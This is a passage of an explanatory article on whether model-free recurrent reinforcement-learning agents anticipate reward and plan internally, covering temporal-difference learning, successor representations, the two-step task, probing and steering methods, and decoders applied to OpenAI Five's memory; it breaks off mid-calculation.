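# Do model-free recurrent agents anticipate reward and plan internally?

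## What it would mean for a model-free agent to look ahead

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Training changes the agent so that it receives more total reward in the long run. The environment can be a video game, a maze, a puzzle or a robot's physical surroundings.

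Model-based reinforcement learning methods use a model of the environment to predict what each action leads to, and use those predictions to decide what to do. Model-free methods do not use such a model. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* defines them as learning a controller without learning a model.

Planning has usually been associated with model-based agents. A chess program, for example, tries moves on an internal board before it makes one. Nobody builds such a board into a model-free agent. Yet some model-free agents with memory carry information about rewards they have not yet received and moves they have not yet made, and in a few of them the activity before a move resembles working through alternatives. Whether that counts as planning depends on the evidence and on how planning is defined, since a network can hold information about the future for several different reasons.

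### Reward, value and the temporal-difference update

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s of the environment. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the very next step contributes 10 to the return. The same reward one step later contributes 9, and a step after that 8.1. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. The Q-value is the same expectation with the first action fixed:

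V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

An agent with Q-values can take the action with the highest Q-value. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that state values alone do not yield a policy, because the agent would also have to know which state each action leads to.

The environment hands out rewards but never values, so the agent has to estimate them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts the classical methods by what they need. Dynamic programming, which goes back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s, computes values from a known model. Monte Carlo methods wait for whole episodes to finish and average the returns. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton formalised in 1988, needs neither. After every step it nudges the old estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the state just reached:

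V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + η [rₜ₊₁ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

The learning rate η sets the size of the nudge, and the term in brackets is the temporal-difference error.

In this example, an agent starts on square 3 of a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It can step left or right. Reaching square 5 gives a reward of 10, reaching square 1 gives 4, and reaching either one ends the episode. We assume the policy is always to go right, with γ = 0.9, η = 0.5 and every estimate at zero.

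On the first trip, the step from 3 to 4 leaves V(3) at zero, since it brings no reward and the estimate for square 4 is still zero. The step from 4 to 5 brings 10, so V(4) becomes 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. On the second trip, V(3) rises to 0 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25, and V(4) to 7.5. On the third, V(3) reaches 2.25 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25) = 4.5. Further trips bring V(4) close to 10 and V(3) close to 9. Square 3 itself never gives a reward, but the agent has learned to anticipate the reward two steps away, without any record of how the squares connect.

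Q-learning applies the same kind of correction to Q-values. Many deep-learning agents instead learn a policy and a value estimate side by side, an arrangement that goes by the name of actor-critic. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents this way on several games, among them Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their network outputs a probability for each action (the actor) and an estimate v of the return (the critic). Training shifts the policy's weights in the direction

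(g − v) ∇ log π(a)

where g is an estimate of the return that followed action a. An action that did better than v becomes more likely, and one that did worse becomes less likely. Nothing in this rule asks the network to predict its next observation. It does need a forecast of reward at every step, so anyone who finds expected reward in such a network's activations has found something that training put there on purpose.

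### Recurrent networks

Five numbers in a table will do for a corridor. For a game with more states than anyone could list, a neural network takes the table's place. A feedforward network computes each action from the current observation alone. A recurrent network also receives its own earlier activations:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here oₜ is the observation, f is the function the network has learned, and hₜ is the hidden state carried into the next step. Suppose a light flashes on the first step to show which end of a long corridor has the larger reward, and every square after that looks alike. A feedforward agent can't use the flash after the first step, but a recurrent agent can, because the flash changed h₁, h₁ was used to compute h₂, and so on down the corridor. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the hidden state as an implicit summary of past observations that can stand in for the state in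 any standard algorithm.

A common recurrent design is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It keeps a separate memory, the cell state, and controls it with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at every step. The keep-gate sets how much of each old entry survives, the input gate sets how much new material is added, and the output gate sets how much of the cell state appears in the output. For example, if the keep-gate is 0.9, the old entry 0.8, the input gate 0.5 and the new material 0.4, the entry becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.92. With the keep-gate near 1 and the input gate near 0, an entry can last for a very long time. Below, "hidden state" means both the cell state and the output.

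In Sokoban the agent sees the whole board at every step, so it has little need to remember earlier observations. But a recurrent network can also use its hidden state to carry the intermediate results of a long computation from one time step to the next, which Guez and colleagues point out a feedforward network cannot do. They also let their network run f several times on each observation before the agent moved, and each run is called a tick. If a model-free network does work anything out before acting, it can compute over these ticks and time steps and store its intermediate results in the hidden state.

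### What the label "model-free" leaves open

"Model-free" describes how an agent learned and which parts its designers supplied, not what its trained weights compute. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that the designers of a model-based agent decide where its model sits and how it learns, so we know the model exists. A model-free agent has no explicit model, but researchers have reported what look like internal representations of the world in some of these agents, such as map-like activity in agents trained to navigate.

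*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) observes that neural networks are general-purpose function approximators, so a model-free agent could in principle learn the computations of a planning algorithm. But because training optimizes only for reward, a network large enough to represent a search procedure may instead learn a method that needs less computation and earns the same reward.

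There is at least one case on the other side. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly decoded the weights of a Sokoban agent with purely model-free training. They found pieces of a transition model, a representation of how each action changes the state of the environment.

*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) uses the label more strictly, defining a model-free agent as one with no access to a transition model. This definition is easy to apply to an algorithm that stores its knowledge in tables, since anyone can check whether one of them is a transition model. Calling a trained network model-free in this sense would require testing whether it has learned a transition model.

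### Cached values, successor representations and look-ahead

Carvalho and colleagues distinguish predictive models from predictive representations, which is more helpful here than the label "model-free". A predictive model can run forward and, given enough computing time, answer almost any question about what will happen. A predictive representation stores the answers to certain questions in advance, which makes it fast but inflexible. An agent in the corridor could use two kinds of stored answer, or it could run a model forward.

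After enough training under the rightward policy, the agent has two cached values for square 3. Q(3, right) is 9. Q(3, left) is 7.29 (0.9³ × 10), because after one step left, the usual policy would take the agent back to the right-hand end, where it would receive the 10 on the fourth step. The agent compares the two values and goes right, but neither value specifies which squares it will visit or in what order.

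**Successor representation.** Here the agent stores how often it expects to visit each state s′ in the future, with later visits discounted:

M(s, s′) = E[1(s₁ = s′) + γ 1(s₂ = s′) + γ² 1(s₃ = s′) + … | s₀ = s]

The term 1(·) equals one when the statement inside it is true and zero otherwise. From square 3 under the rightward policy, M(3, 4) = 1, M(3, 5) = 0.9, and every other entry is zero. The agent stores the reward of each state separately, in a list r, and multiplies:

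V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′), or V = M r for all states at once

For square 3 that gives 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same answer as before. The agent can also learn M by temporal differences, using visits instead of rewards. A version of M that also fixes the first action gives Q-values. Computing a value takes one multiplication and no simulated steps.

The third agent looks ahead using a transition model, which represents where each move leads. For example, moving left from square 3 leads to square 2, and moving right leads to square 4. When the agent must decide, it computes the consequences of possible actions. The two mixed sequences end back on square 3 and yield nothing. Moving left twice yields 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and moving right twice yields 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent goes right.

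All three agents therefore behave identically until the corridor changes. Suppose each agent has registered a change but has not yet walked the corridor again.

| Agent on square 3 | Original corridor | Square 5 now pays 2 | Square 5 pays 10, but a wall blocks the way from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached value | right 9, left 7.29: goes right | right 9, left 7.29: goes right | right 9, left 7.29: goes right |
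| Successor representation | right 9, left 7.29: goes right | right 1.8, left 1.46: goes right | right 9, left 7.29: goes right |
| Look-ahead, two steps deep | right 9, left 3.6: goes right | right 1.8, left 3.6: goes left | right 0, left 3.6: goes left |

The cached agent cannot use the news directly. Its values will fall only as it walks to square 5 and collects the lower rewards. The successor representation takes in the new reward at once, by changing one entry in r, and correctly cuts the value of going right to 1.8. It still makes the wrong choice, because M describes a habit of going right and so assigns no visits to square 1, which leaves the reward of 4 there out of the calculation. Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the policy and call the resulting estimates a good first guess. M cannot be corrected for the wall in the same way, because it merges the individual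 transitions into totals and has no separate entry for the step from 4 to 5. Only the look-ahead agent gets both cases right, because its model now includes the change, and with an outdated model it would walk into the wall like the others.

Look-ahead takes a lot of computation because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions available at each step, there are four sequences over two steps and more than a million over twenty. Practical planners therefore use learned values to decide which branches are worth following, so a single system often combines cached knowledge with look-ahead.

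The first two agents anticipate reward without simulating anything, so finding information about coming reward in a network's hidden state doesn't distinguish among the three. Information about coming positions doesn't show simulation either, because a successor representation also contains it. Its entries of 1 and 0.9 look like a route when laid out along the corridor. In a larger grid that Carvalho and colleagues use as an illustration, the successor representation of the best policy is highest along the shortest path to the goal, fades with distance, and is zero off the path. A researcher could therefore decode a path from an agent that had not simulated one.

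The division between stored and computed forecasts is also less clear in a network than in a table. A table stores forecasts for one corridor, but a network trained on thousands of mazes might produce a serviceable forecast for a new maze in a single pass, and it is not obvious which kind of forecast that is.

### Rival definitions of planning

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compares how several fields define planning. In classical artificial intelligence, planning is a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. Neuroscientists have defined it as choosing actions by the desirability of their outcomes. In reinforcement learning, it usually means that when the agent has to act, it uses a world model to pick the actions with the best predicted consequences. The standard example is MuZero,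 a game-playing program that runs a tree search over a model it has learned.

Planning can also mean background planning, in which a model helps improve the policy or values during training. An agent trained this way can still act from cached values alone, so background planning is not evidence that the agent looks ahead when choosing an action.

By the traditional definition, the look-ahead agent in the corridor plans and the other two do not. This definition is a problem because it requires the model to be explicit. If "explicit" means that somebody designed the model as a component, then no model-free network plans, whatever its weights compute, and there is no point in examining its internals to check.

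Guez and colleagues objected that such definitions emphasise the mechanism of explicit look-ahead over its effect, foresight. They asked whether a definition should exclude a deep network that had learned from examples to emulate a planner almost perfectly. They took a behaviourist approach, and expected three things of a planning agent. It should generalise across a huge number of possible layouts, because a local search can work out answers that a simple function approximator would struggle to predict. It should learn from relatively little data, since the rules of a game are often easier to learn than the value of every position. It should also do better with more time to think.

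These tests allow model-free agents to count as planners, but perhaps too many would qualify. Bush and colleagues reply that such behaviour might come from other mechanisms, such as a set of complex learned heuristics, that produce planning-like results in the environments studied. The tests can also miss agents that do plan, since one that searched diligently through a bad model might generalise poorly and fail. Even the imagined emulator might not pass, because extra thinking time might not help it if it reproduced the planner's choices in a single pass.

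Bush and colleagues return to a definition based on mechanism, but they do not require an explicit model. They define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. It can make these predictions in any way. Cached values do not meet the first condition because they contain no sequence of actions. The successor representation predicts consequences, but only as totals under the agent's current policy, so it also seems to fall short. A network that had learned to do what the look-ahead agent does would qualify, whether or not it had an identifiable model.

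Evaluation is the loosest of the three conditions. Bush and colleagues count signs that the agent avoids or improves bad plans as evaluation, so the network does not have to score each plan.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, complained that the claim of internal planning had never been made precise, and they separated representing a plan from searching for one. A plan is the sequence of the agent's future actions. Every agent has a plan in that sense, so the question is whether the network represents it. A plan is *causally represented* if a simple model m, such as a logistic regression, can take the current neural state z and a hypothetical future situation s and predict the action the agent will take there, and if changing z changes the plan accordingly. *Search* is more demanding because the agent must generate several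 plans, whole or partial, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value.

Taken literally, the first half of this definition counts a remembered cue as a causally represented plan. In the corridor with the flashing light, the recurrent agent's hidden state stores one fact, that the right-hand end gives more reward. A simple model can use that fact to predict "right" for every square to come, and if an experimenter flips the stored fact, the agent walks left. Remembering the cue would not satisfy Bush and colleagues, because the agent does not evaluate a course of action by its consequences.

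The definition of search excludes a lot that many people would call planning. For example, a network might form a single route, repair it where it hits a wall, and then follow it. Bush and colleagues would count this as planning, but the network does not search, because it never compares two candidate routes and picks the better one. Taufeeque and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their Sokoban agent. They concluded that the network causally represents a plan and, with low confidence, that it does not search.

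## How look-ahead is told apart from a reflection of the input

Two obvious ways to look for planning in a trained network are to study the agent's choices and to test whether its future can be decoded from its hidden state. Both methods can give false positives. A simple habit can produce the same choices as planning, and a signal copied from the input can predict the agent's next dozen moves.

### The two-step task

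Neuroscientists designed the two-step task to test whether people and animals choose by cached value or by look-ahead. In each trial, the subject chooses between two actions. Each action usually leads to one of two second-stage states and occasionally to the other, and that state may or may not give a reward.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Jane Wang and colleagues gave a version of this task to a recurrent agent. From the starting state S1, action a1 leads to S2 with probability 0.75 and to S3 with probability 0.25. Action a2 reverses these probabilities. One second-stage state gives a reward of 1 on 90% of visits, and the other on 10%. The two states swap reward probabilities at random between episodes, so the agent has to learn in each episode which one is better. The transition probabilities never change.

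Trials with a rare transition matter most. Suppose the agent takes a2, which rarely leads to S2, but lands in S2 and gets a reward. An agent with cached values credits a2. If both actions started at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5, the value of a2 rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, so the agent repeats a2. An agent that looks ahead credits S2 instead and switches to a1, which usually leads there. Researchers therefore measure how often the subject repeats its first choice after each type of trial.

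| Last trial | Cached values | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeats | repeats |
| Rare transition, reward | repeats | switches |
| Common transition, no reward | switches | switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | switches | repeats |

The agent was an LSTM that received its previous action and reward as inputs. The researchers trained it with a model-free actor-critic method and then fixed its weights, so anything it learned during a test episode had to be stored in its hidden state. Its choices matched the look-ahead column. Its performance fell to chance without the reward input.

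### A belief and a habit

An agent could produce the same choices without any look-ahead. Suppose its hidden state holds a belief, meaning a probability that it updates from evidence, that S2 is the rich state. The belief starts at 0.5. After the rare transition to S2 and the reward there, Bayes' rule gives

P(S2 is rich | reward in S2) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

This calculation doesn't use the action, because how the agent reached S2 is not evidence about how likely S2 is to give reward. The agent also needs a habit of choosing a1 when S2 is probably the high-reward state and a2 when S3 probably is. It can learn this habit through model-free training over many episodes. Because the agent's belief that S2 is the high-reward state is 0.9, the habit makes it switch to a1.

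A look-ahead agent with the same belief would first value S2 at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and S3 at 0.18. It would then use the transition probabilities to value a1 at 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.66 and a2 at 0.34. It would therefore choose a1, as the habit does, but the habit makes that choice without representing where a1 leads.

The agent can store its belief as a counter instead of a probability. With these payoffs, each reward in S2 or miss in S3 multiplies the odds that S2 is rich by nine, and each miss in S2 or reward in S3 divides them by nine. A counter that goes up by one in the first case and down by one in the second holds all the information the agent needs. An LSTM can keep this counter in one entry of its cell state, with the keep-gate near 1.

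Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) had described this problem a year earlier in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*. They simulated several agents on a simplified two-step task with transition probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. One second-stage state gave a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these rates swapped every 50 trials. Their "latent-state" agent combined a fixed habit with a Bayesian belief that allowed for a small chance of a swap between trials. Its choices looked very much like a planner's, and it earned about as much reward. An even simpler agent treated the second-stage state and outcome of the last trial as a cue, and used ordinary model-free updates to learn which action to take after each of the four possible cues. It also switched actions after rewarded trials with a rare transition.

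The test could mislead even when an agent used only plain cached values. In the simplified task, an agent that ignored transitions was still more likely to repeat its choice after a rewarded common transition than after a rewarded rare one. When its cached values already strongly favour the better action, the agent usually takes that action, which more often leads to a common transition with a reward. Rewarded common transitions therefore come disproportionately from times when the agent would have repeated its choice anyway. Akam and colleagues removed this artefact by adding a term to the analysis for whether the last choice had been the correct one. The correction does not identify the agents with habits, because their choices really do depend on the combination of transition and reward.

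*Learning to reinforcement learn* cites this work and suggests that its own network may have operated in this way. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained eight networks on a version with transition odds of 0.8 and 0.2, and again found choices that matched look-ahead. Several past trials affected each choice, which rules out an agent that uses only the last trial as a cue. The temporal-difference errors computed from one network's value output also closely matched those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89). But a good belief about which state is more likely to give reward yields the same reward forecasts. In supplementary analyses, a strategy based on inferring this latent state fitted the network's choices about as well as planning did, and Wang and colleagues could not rule it out. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent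 Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) supports this simpler explanation. It argues that activity in such networks acts as a belief state, and that this helps to explain some of the "model-based" results.

Whether the latent-state agent has a model depends partly on how "model" is defined. Akam and colleagues call the agent's belief a form of world model, but the belief contains no prediction of the state that follows an action. The agent also forms no sequence of actions, so it does not plan by Bush and colleagues' definition.

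One remedy is to change the transitions too. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap. A reward in S2 then no longer always favours the same action, so the simple habit fails. An agent could still track which state is rewarded and which transitions are common, and learn the right action for each of the four combinations. This is harder to learn, but a network can be trained for far longer than a rat, so the change makes the shortcut less likely without ruling it out.

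### A hidden state that copies a red light

Akam and colleagues also suggested using neural data to distinguish strategies that behaviour alone cannot. A researcher can record every activation in an artificial network, but decoding those activations can produce its own kind of false positive.

Suppose a maze has a light at its entrance. Red means that a reward of 10 lies to the left at a junction twelve steps away, and green means that it lies to the right. The trained agent always turns toward the reward. One entry in its hidden state is 1 when the light is red and 0 when it is green. From that entry alone, a researcher can predict the turn twelve steps in advance, and the reward after it, without error. But the agent may only have copied the light, without computing anything about the junction. The researcher could have made the same prediction from the camera image, because the color of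 the light predicts the turn.

If the light goes out after the first step, the hidden state still predicts the turn but the current image does not. A researcher who compares only these two will find a large gap and may mistake memory of the light for look-ahead. A fair comparison tests the hidden state against everything the agent has observed so far.

### Linear probes and macro F1

The tool for reading information out of activations is a probe. To train one, a researcher lets the agent play many episodes, records its activations g, and labels each moment with something the agent did later, such as turning left. A linear probe then computes one score, called a logit, for each possible label k:

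ℓₖ = wₖ · g

The probe learns the weights wₖ, and some versions add a constant to each logit. The probe predicts the label with the highest logit. For example, if g = (0.8, −0.2, 0.5) and the weights are (2, 0, 1) for "left" and (−1, 1, 0) for "right", the logits are 2.1 and −1.0, so the probe predicts "left". If the target is a quantity such as future reward, the probe is an ordinary linear regression.

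Researchers usually keep probes simple. A large neural network could learn to predict an agent's moves from the layout of a maze by solving the maze itself, so its success would reveal little about the agent. A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples. Bush and colleagues used probes with as few as 160 weights and tested them on episodes not used in training. Another precaution is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels. If it still scores well on its training data, it has enough capacity to memorise.

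Accuracy can be misleading. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of an 8 × 8 board, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible labels are up, down, left, right and never. If the agent will push boxes off 8 of the 64 squares, a probe that always predicts "never" is right on the other 56, which gives it 87.5% accuracy without using any information about the agent's internal state.

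The F1 score of a label combines two fractions. Precision P is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall R is the share of its true cases that the probe finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. For the lazy probe, "never" has a precision of 0.875 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.93. The other four labels each have an F1 of 0, so the macro F1 is 0.93 / 5, or about 0.19.

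### Why decoded reward is weak evidence

Because training makes an actor-critic network forecast reward, a probe for expected reward is almost bound to succeed. In Wang and colleagues' network, for instance, the value estimate comes from a single linear unit attached to the LSTM:

v = w · h + b

The agent's value head is already a linear probe for expected return, and training adjusted both its weights w and the rest of the network until it worked. Training another probe for the same quantity repeats part of that process. If the new probe succeeds, that is weak evidence of planning, since cached values alone can forecast reward.

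The next action has the same problem, since the policy is usually another simple readout of the hidden state. Better targets are quantities that training did not directly require, such as the action five steps from now, the final position of a particular box, or the reward on a path the agent will not take.

A probe that predicts where the agent will go may be using only the critic's value estimate, v. In a maze where the left arm gives a reward of 10 and the right arm gives 4, a high v indicates that the agent is heading left. A researcher can check for this by training the same probe on v alone. If the probe scores higher on the full hidden state, the improvement does not come from v.

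### What an observation baseline can show

The standard control for a reflected cue is an observation baseline, which is the same kind of probe trained on the raw observation instead of the activations. In the maze with the red light still on, both probes would be perfect, so the result would not show that the hidden state adds anything to the observation. If the probe on the activations does much better, the agent has either remembered something or transformed what it sees into a more usable form.

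In a game like Sokoban, the comparison cannot show that the hidden state holds information about the future that is missing from the board and the agent's earlier state. The agent sees the whole board oₜ, and the rules leave nothing to chance. If the agent always takes its most probable action, everything that follows comes from three fixed functions:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), aₜ = π(hₜ), oₜ₊₁ = T(oₜ, aₜ)

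Here π picks the action and T is the rules of the game. Anyone who knows these functions, the current board and the previous hidden state can compute the next action, the next board, and so on to the end of the episode. On the first step, the previous hidden state is the same in every episode, so the board alone determines the whole game. A powerful enough probe could, in principle, predict every move from the first board.

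So when a linear probe can predict the future from the hidden state but not from the board, the network has made information that was implicit in the board more explicit. Planning is one way to do this, but good heuristics are another, and the baseline does not distinguish between them.

The size of the gap also depends on how powerful the baseline is. When Bush and colleagues gave their probes a 3 × 3 patch instead of a single square, the probes on the agent's cell state hardly improved, while those on the raw board improved significantly. Using a small neural network as the baseline would probably narrow the gap further. Comparing baselines of increasing power gives some idea of how much computation the agent has contributed.

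No probe can predict the future perfectly if the agent samples its actions at random or the game involves chance. When the agent sees only part of its surroundings, its hidden state can hold information that the current observation lacks, so the baseline also needs the history of observations.

### Untrained networks and matched observations

A recurrent network with random weights mixes new inputs with traces of old ones. If the red light flashes at the entrance, its trace may last long enough for a probe to detect it halfway down the corridor, even though the network has learned nothing. Probing an untrained copy of the agent's architecture shows how much information can be decoded without training. If the trained agent scores no better, training did not produce the apparent foresight. If it scores better, training has made a difference, but it may only have taught the network to remember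 the light for longer.

Researchers can also compare moments when the agent sees exactly the same thing but later acts differently. In the corridor after the light has gone out, the view is identical whether the agent will turn left or right. A baseline that uses only the current observation can then do no better than chance, so a successful probe must be using information held in the agent's hidden state. That information may still be a remembered cue. Matching the whole history would not settle the question, because two runs of the same network with identical inputs and actions end in identical hidden states, leaving no difference for the probe to detect.

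It is more useful to test cases where the easy cue gives the wrong answer. For example, the goal may be to the left while a wall forces the agent to go right first. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Represented but Not Used*, using language models that moved through a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles. They trained a probe to rank the four possible moves by the remaining distance to the goal, based on the part of the map the model had seen. A simple baseline ranked the moves by distance as if there were no obstacles. When a detour was necessary, the baseline ranked the moves wrongly, but the probe still recovered the right order. This rules out one shortcut, but a network could have learned a better one, and nobody can list every shortcut in advance.

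### Stopping the input and adding time

During ordinary play, a hidden state changes partly because the input changes. If decoded positions move along a corridor while the agent walks down it, they may only reflect what the agent sees. To rule this out, a researcher can freeze the input by showing the network the same observation repeatedly, or blank it by replacing it with zeros. Any further change then comes from the network's own dynamics. This test matters for a network paused at the junction of a T-shaped maze, where decoded positions run ahead of the agent.

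Activity that continues without new input may not be look-ahead. A recurrent network can drift, oscillate or settle slowly under a constant input, and it can replay a familiar sequence without comparing it to anything. Blanking the input also creates a situation that may never have occurred in training, so a failure to continue is hard to interpret.

Another test is whether extra computation helps, since searching for an answer or building one gradually takes time, while a stored answer is available at once. The researcher holds the agent still for a few steps and measures whether its decoded plans or its later performance improve. Bush and colleagues gave their Sokoban agent 15 extra ticks and found that the decoded plans got better. But such improvement may not come from planning, because in a network with small convolutional filters, information needs several ticks to cross the board whether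 or not the network plans.

Wang and colleagues recognised that the original two-step task could not settle the question, so they designed a follow-up that gave the network extra time to compute. The environment had 32 states with two actions in each. The transitions stayed the same throughout training and testing, but each episode randomly assigned a reward of 5 to one state, 1 to ten states and −1 to the remaining 21. The network received this arrangement as input and had five steps to compute, followed by five to act.

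The agent came close to the best possible score on arrangements it had never seen. It did better than both an agent that took the shortest path to the largest reward and one that used a successor representation. During the five steps before it moved, its value output became steadily more correlated with the reward to come, and its activity began to differ depending on which action it would take third.

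This is much better evidence than the two-step choices. There were more than a billion possible arrangements, so the network could not have stored an answer for each, and its forecasts improved without new information. It could still have learned shortcuts that suit this fixed set of transitions. The improved accuracy also doesn't show whether the network compared several routes or gradually assembled one.

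### Changing the activations

A probe finds a correlation between activations and future behaviour. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers intervene. One method is to add the probe's own weights for a label to the activations:

g ← g + α wₖ

α sets the strength of the push. If wₖ represents "the agent will step left from this square" and the network uses that representation, the agent should now go left there. A big enough push in any direction may disrupt behaviour, so the experiment needs a control. Bush and colleagues compared their edits to the Sokoban agent's plans with random vectors of similar size. These edits are among the most important evidence in the Sokoban case.

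A model can encode information without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied how language models complete rhyming couplets. In the largest models of three families, a probe at the line break could predict the rhyme word that would end the second line. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a prompt with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in 63% of completions at the most effective layer. It had almost no effect in the other 13 models they tested, because those models continued to use the rhyming word in the first line. With only the probe results, a researcher would have wrongly concluded that several models were using a plan.

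The language models in Luo and colleagues' grid had a similar gap. In 34% to 58% of the situations tested, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects. The researchers then measured how activations normally differ when the values of the moves differ, and pushed in that direction instead. This shifted the models' choices more reliably, and neither random directions nor ones learned from shuffled data reproduced the pattern. So the best direction for decoding a quantity is not always the one that controls behaviour, and a failed edit does not prove that a network does not use the information.

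A successful edit to the network's internal state is only limited evidence of planning, because flipping a remembered cue also changes where the agent goes. An edit whose consequences the agent has to work out would be better evidence. If blocking one square of a decoded route makes the network form a new route around it, the network is doing more than retrieving a stored instruction.

### Reading the weights

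The most demanding approach is to explain how the network computes its answer. A researcher identifies what activations stand for, follows the weights that connect them, and predicts the effect of removing one of those connections. This can show things that the other tests only suggest, such as whether part of the network encodes where each move leads, or whether two routes ever compete. Taufeeque and colleagues have done part of this for the Sokoban agent.

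The work is slow, and a partial account can miss a second mechanism that does the same job. The mechanism may also fit none of the usual categories. *From memories to maps* (2025) analyses transformers trained on two planning tasks. Transformers look back over stored inputs instead of carrying a hidden state forward. In the algorithm the paper describes, the network stores intermediate results with its memories of earlier experience and retrieves them when it has to decide. This is neither standard model-free nor standard model-based learning. Whether such a network counts as a planner depends on how much of the computation the definition requires at the moment of choice.

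## OpenAI Five: predicting rewards and objectives from the agent's memory

In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks, beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. Later that year three of its developers reported that the networks' memory held information about attacks up to a minute and a half before they happened, and they called this planning. They supported this claim only with decoding results and reported no observation baseline or intervention.

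### The game and the agent

In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight across a square map, with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Towers defend both sides, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, which chose an action every 0.133 seconds, or about 20,000 steps in a game of about 45 minutes. Each hero had its own copy of the network. The copies shared weights but had separate hidden states. At every step, each copy received about 16,000 numbers describing what the team could see, including the position and recent health of each visible unit and building. After some processing, these went into an LSTM with 4,096 units.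 Linear readouts of the LSTM's state produced the value estimate and, combined with some information about the visible units, the action.

The developers trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy. It learned by self-play, with 80% of games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. OpenAI (2018) stated that the system used no search. Hand-written scripts handled a few jobs, such as buying items. After the system beat the champions, OpenAI (2019) announced that it was retiring it from competition, but first let the public play against it for four days. The system won 99.4% of those 7,257 games.

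### Distant rewards and short gradients

The agent's discount factor was 1 − 1/6300, which gives a time horizon of 6,300 steps, or 14 minutes at 7.5 steps per second. A reward one minute away kept 93% of its value, so the agent could gain by giving up small rewards now to destroy a tower later.

But training traced the effect of earlier hidden states through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, so it could never directly connect a fact stored in memory with the use of that fact a minute later. The value estimate partly makes up for this, because each estimate can learn from a slightly later one, as in the five-square corridor. This teaches the network which situations are promising, but not how to remember a decision. To remember one for longer than two seconds, the LSTM would have to learn gates that preserve an entry across 16 steps and then happen to keep preserving it.

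Many researchers, including those at OpenAI, had expected such long games to require hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a high-level choice such as "attack the middle tower" stays in force while lower-level actions carry it out. OpenAI Five had no such hierarchy. To find what had replaced it, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) examined the LSTM's memory in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*. They reasoned that this memory was one of the few mechanisms that could keep a hero's actions consistent over longer periods, so it should contain information about future plans.

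The state of the game can also keep a hero pursuing the same objective. Suppose a hero and four teammates are standing in front of a damaged tower. Continuing the attack is probably the best move, whatever the network computed a minute ago. The observation includes the tower and the teammates, so the agent could decide to attack again at every step without remembering that it had already started.

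### How the decoders work

Raiman and colleagues trained small networks, called hidden-state decoders, to read the memory. Each decoder was a multilayer perceptron, a feedforward network with one or more layers between input and output, which makes it more powerful than a linear probe. It mapped the LSTM's hidden state to a number describing a future event or reward. The events included "team objectives", such as the hero destroying an enemy tower, and "enemy objectives", such as the enemy destroying a building that belongs to the hero's team. Other decoders predicted where the hero would go, how much gold it would collect, and whether it would soon kill or die.

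For events, which the researchers called milestones, the training label was

yₜ = max(γ yₜ₊₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise. The label is 1 just before the event and shrinks by a factor of γ for every step further back. The decoders used γ = 1 − 1/900, a much faster decay than the agent's own. A tower that falls in 60 seconds is 450 steps away, so its label is

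yₜ = (1 − 1/900)⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

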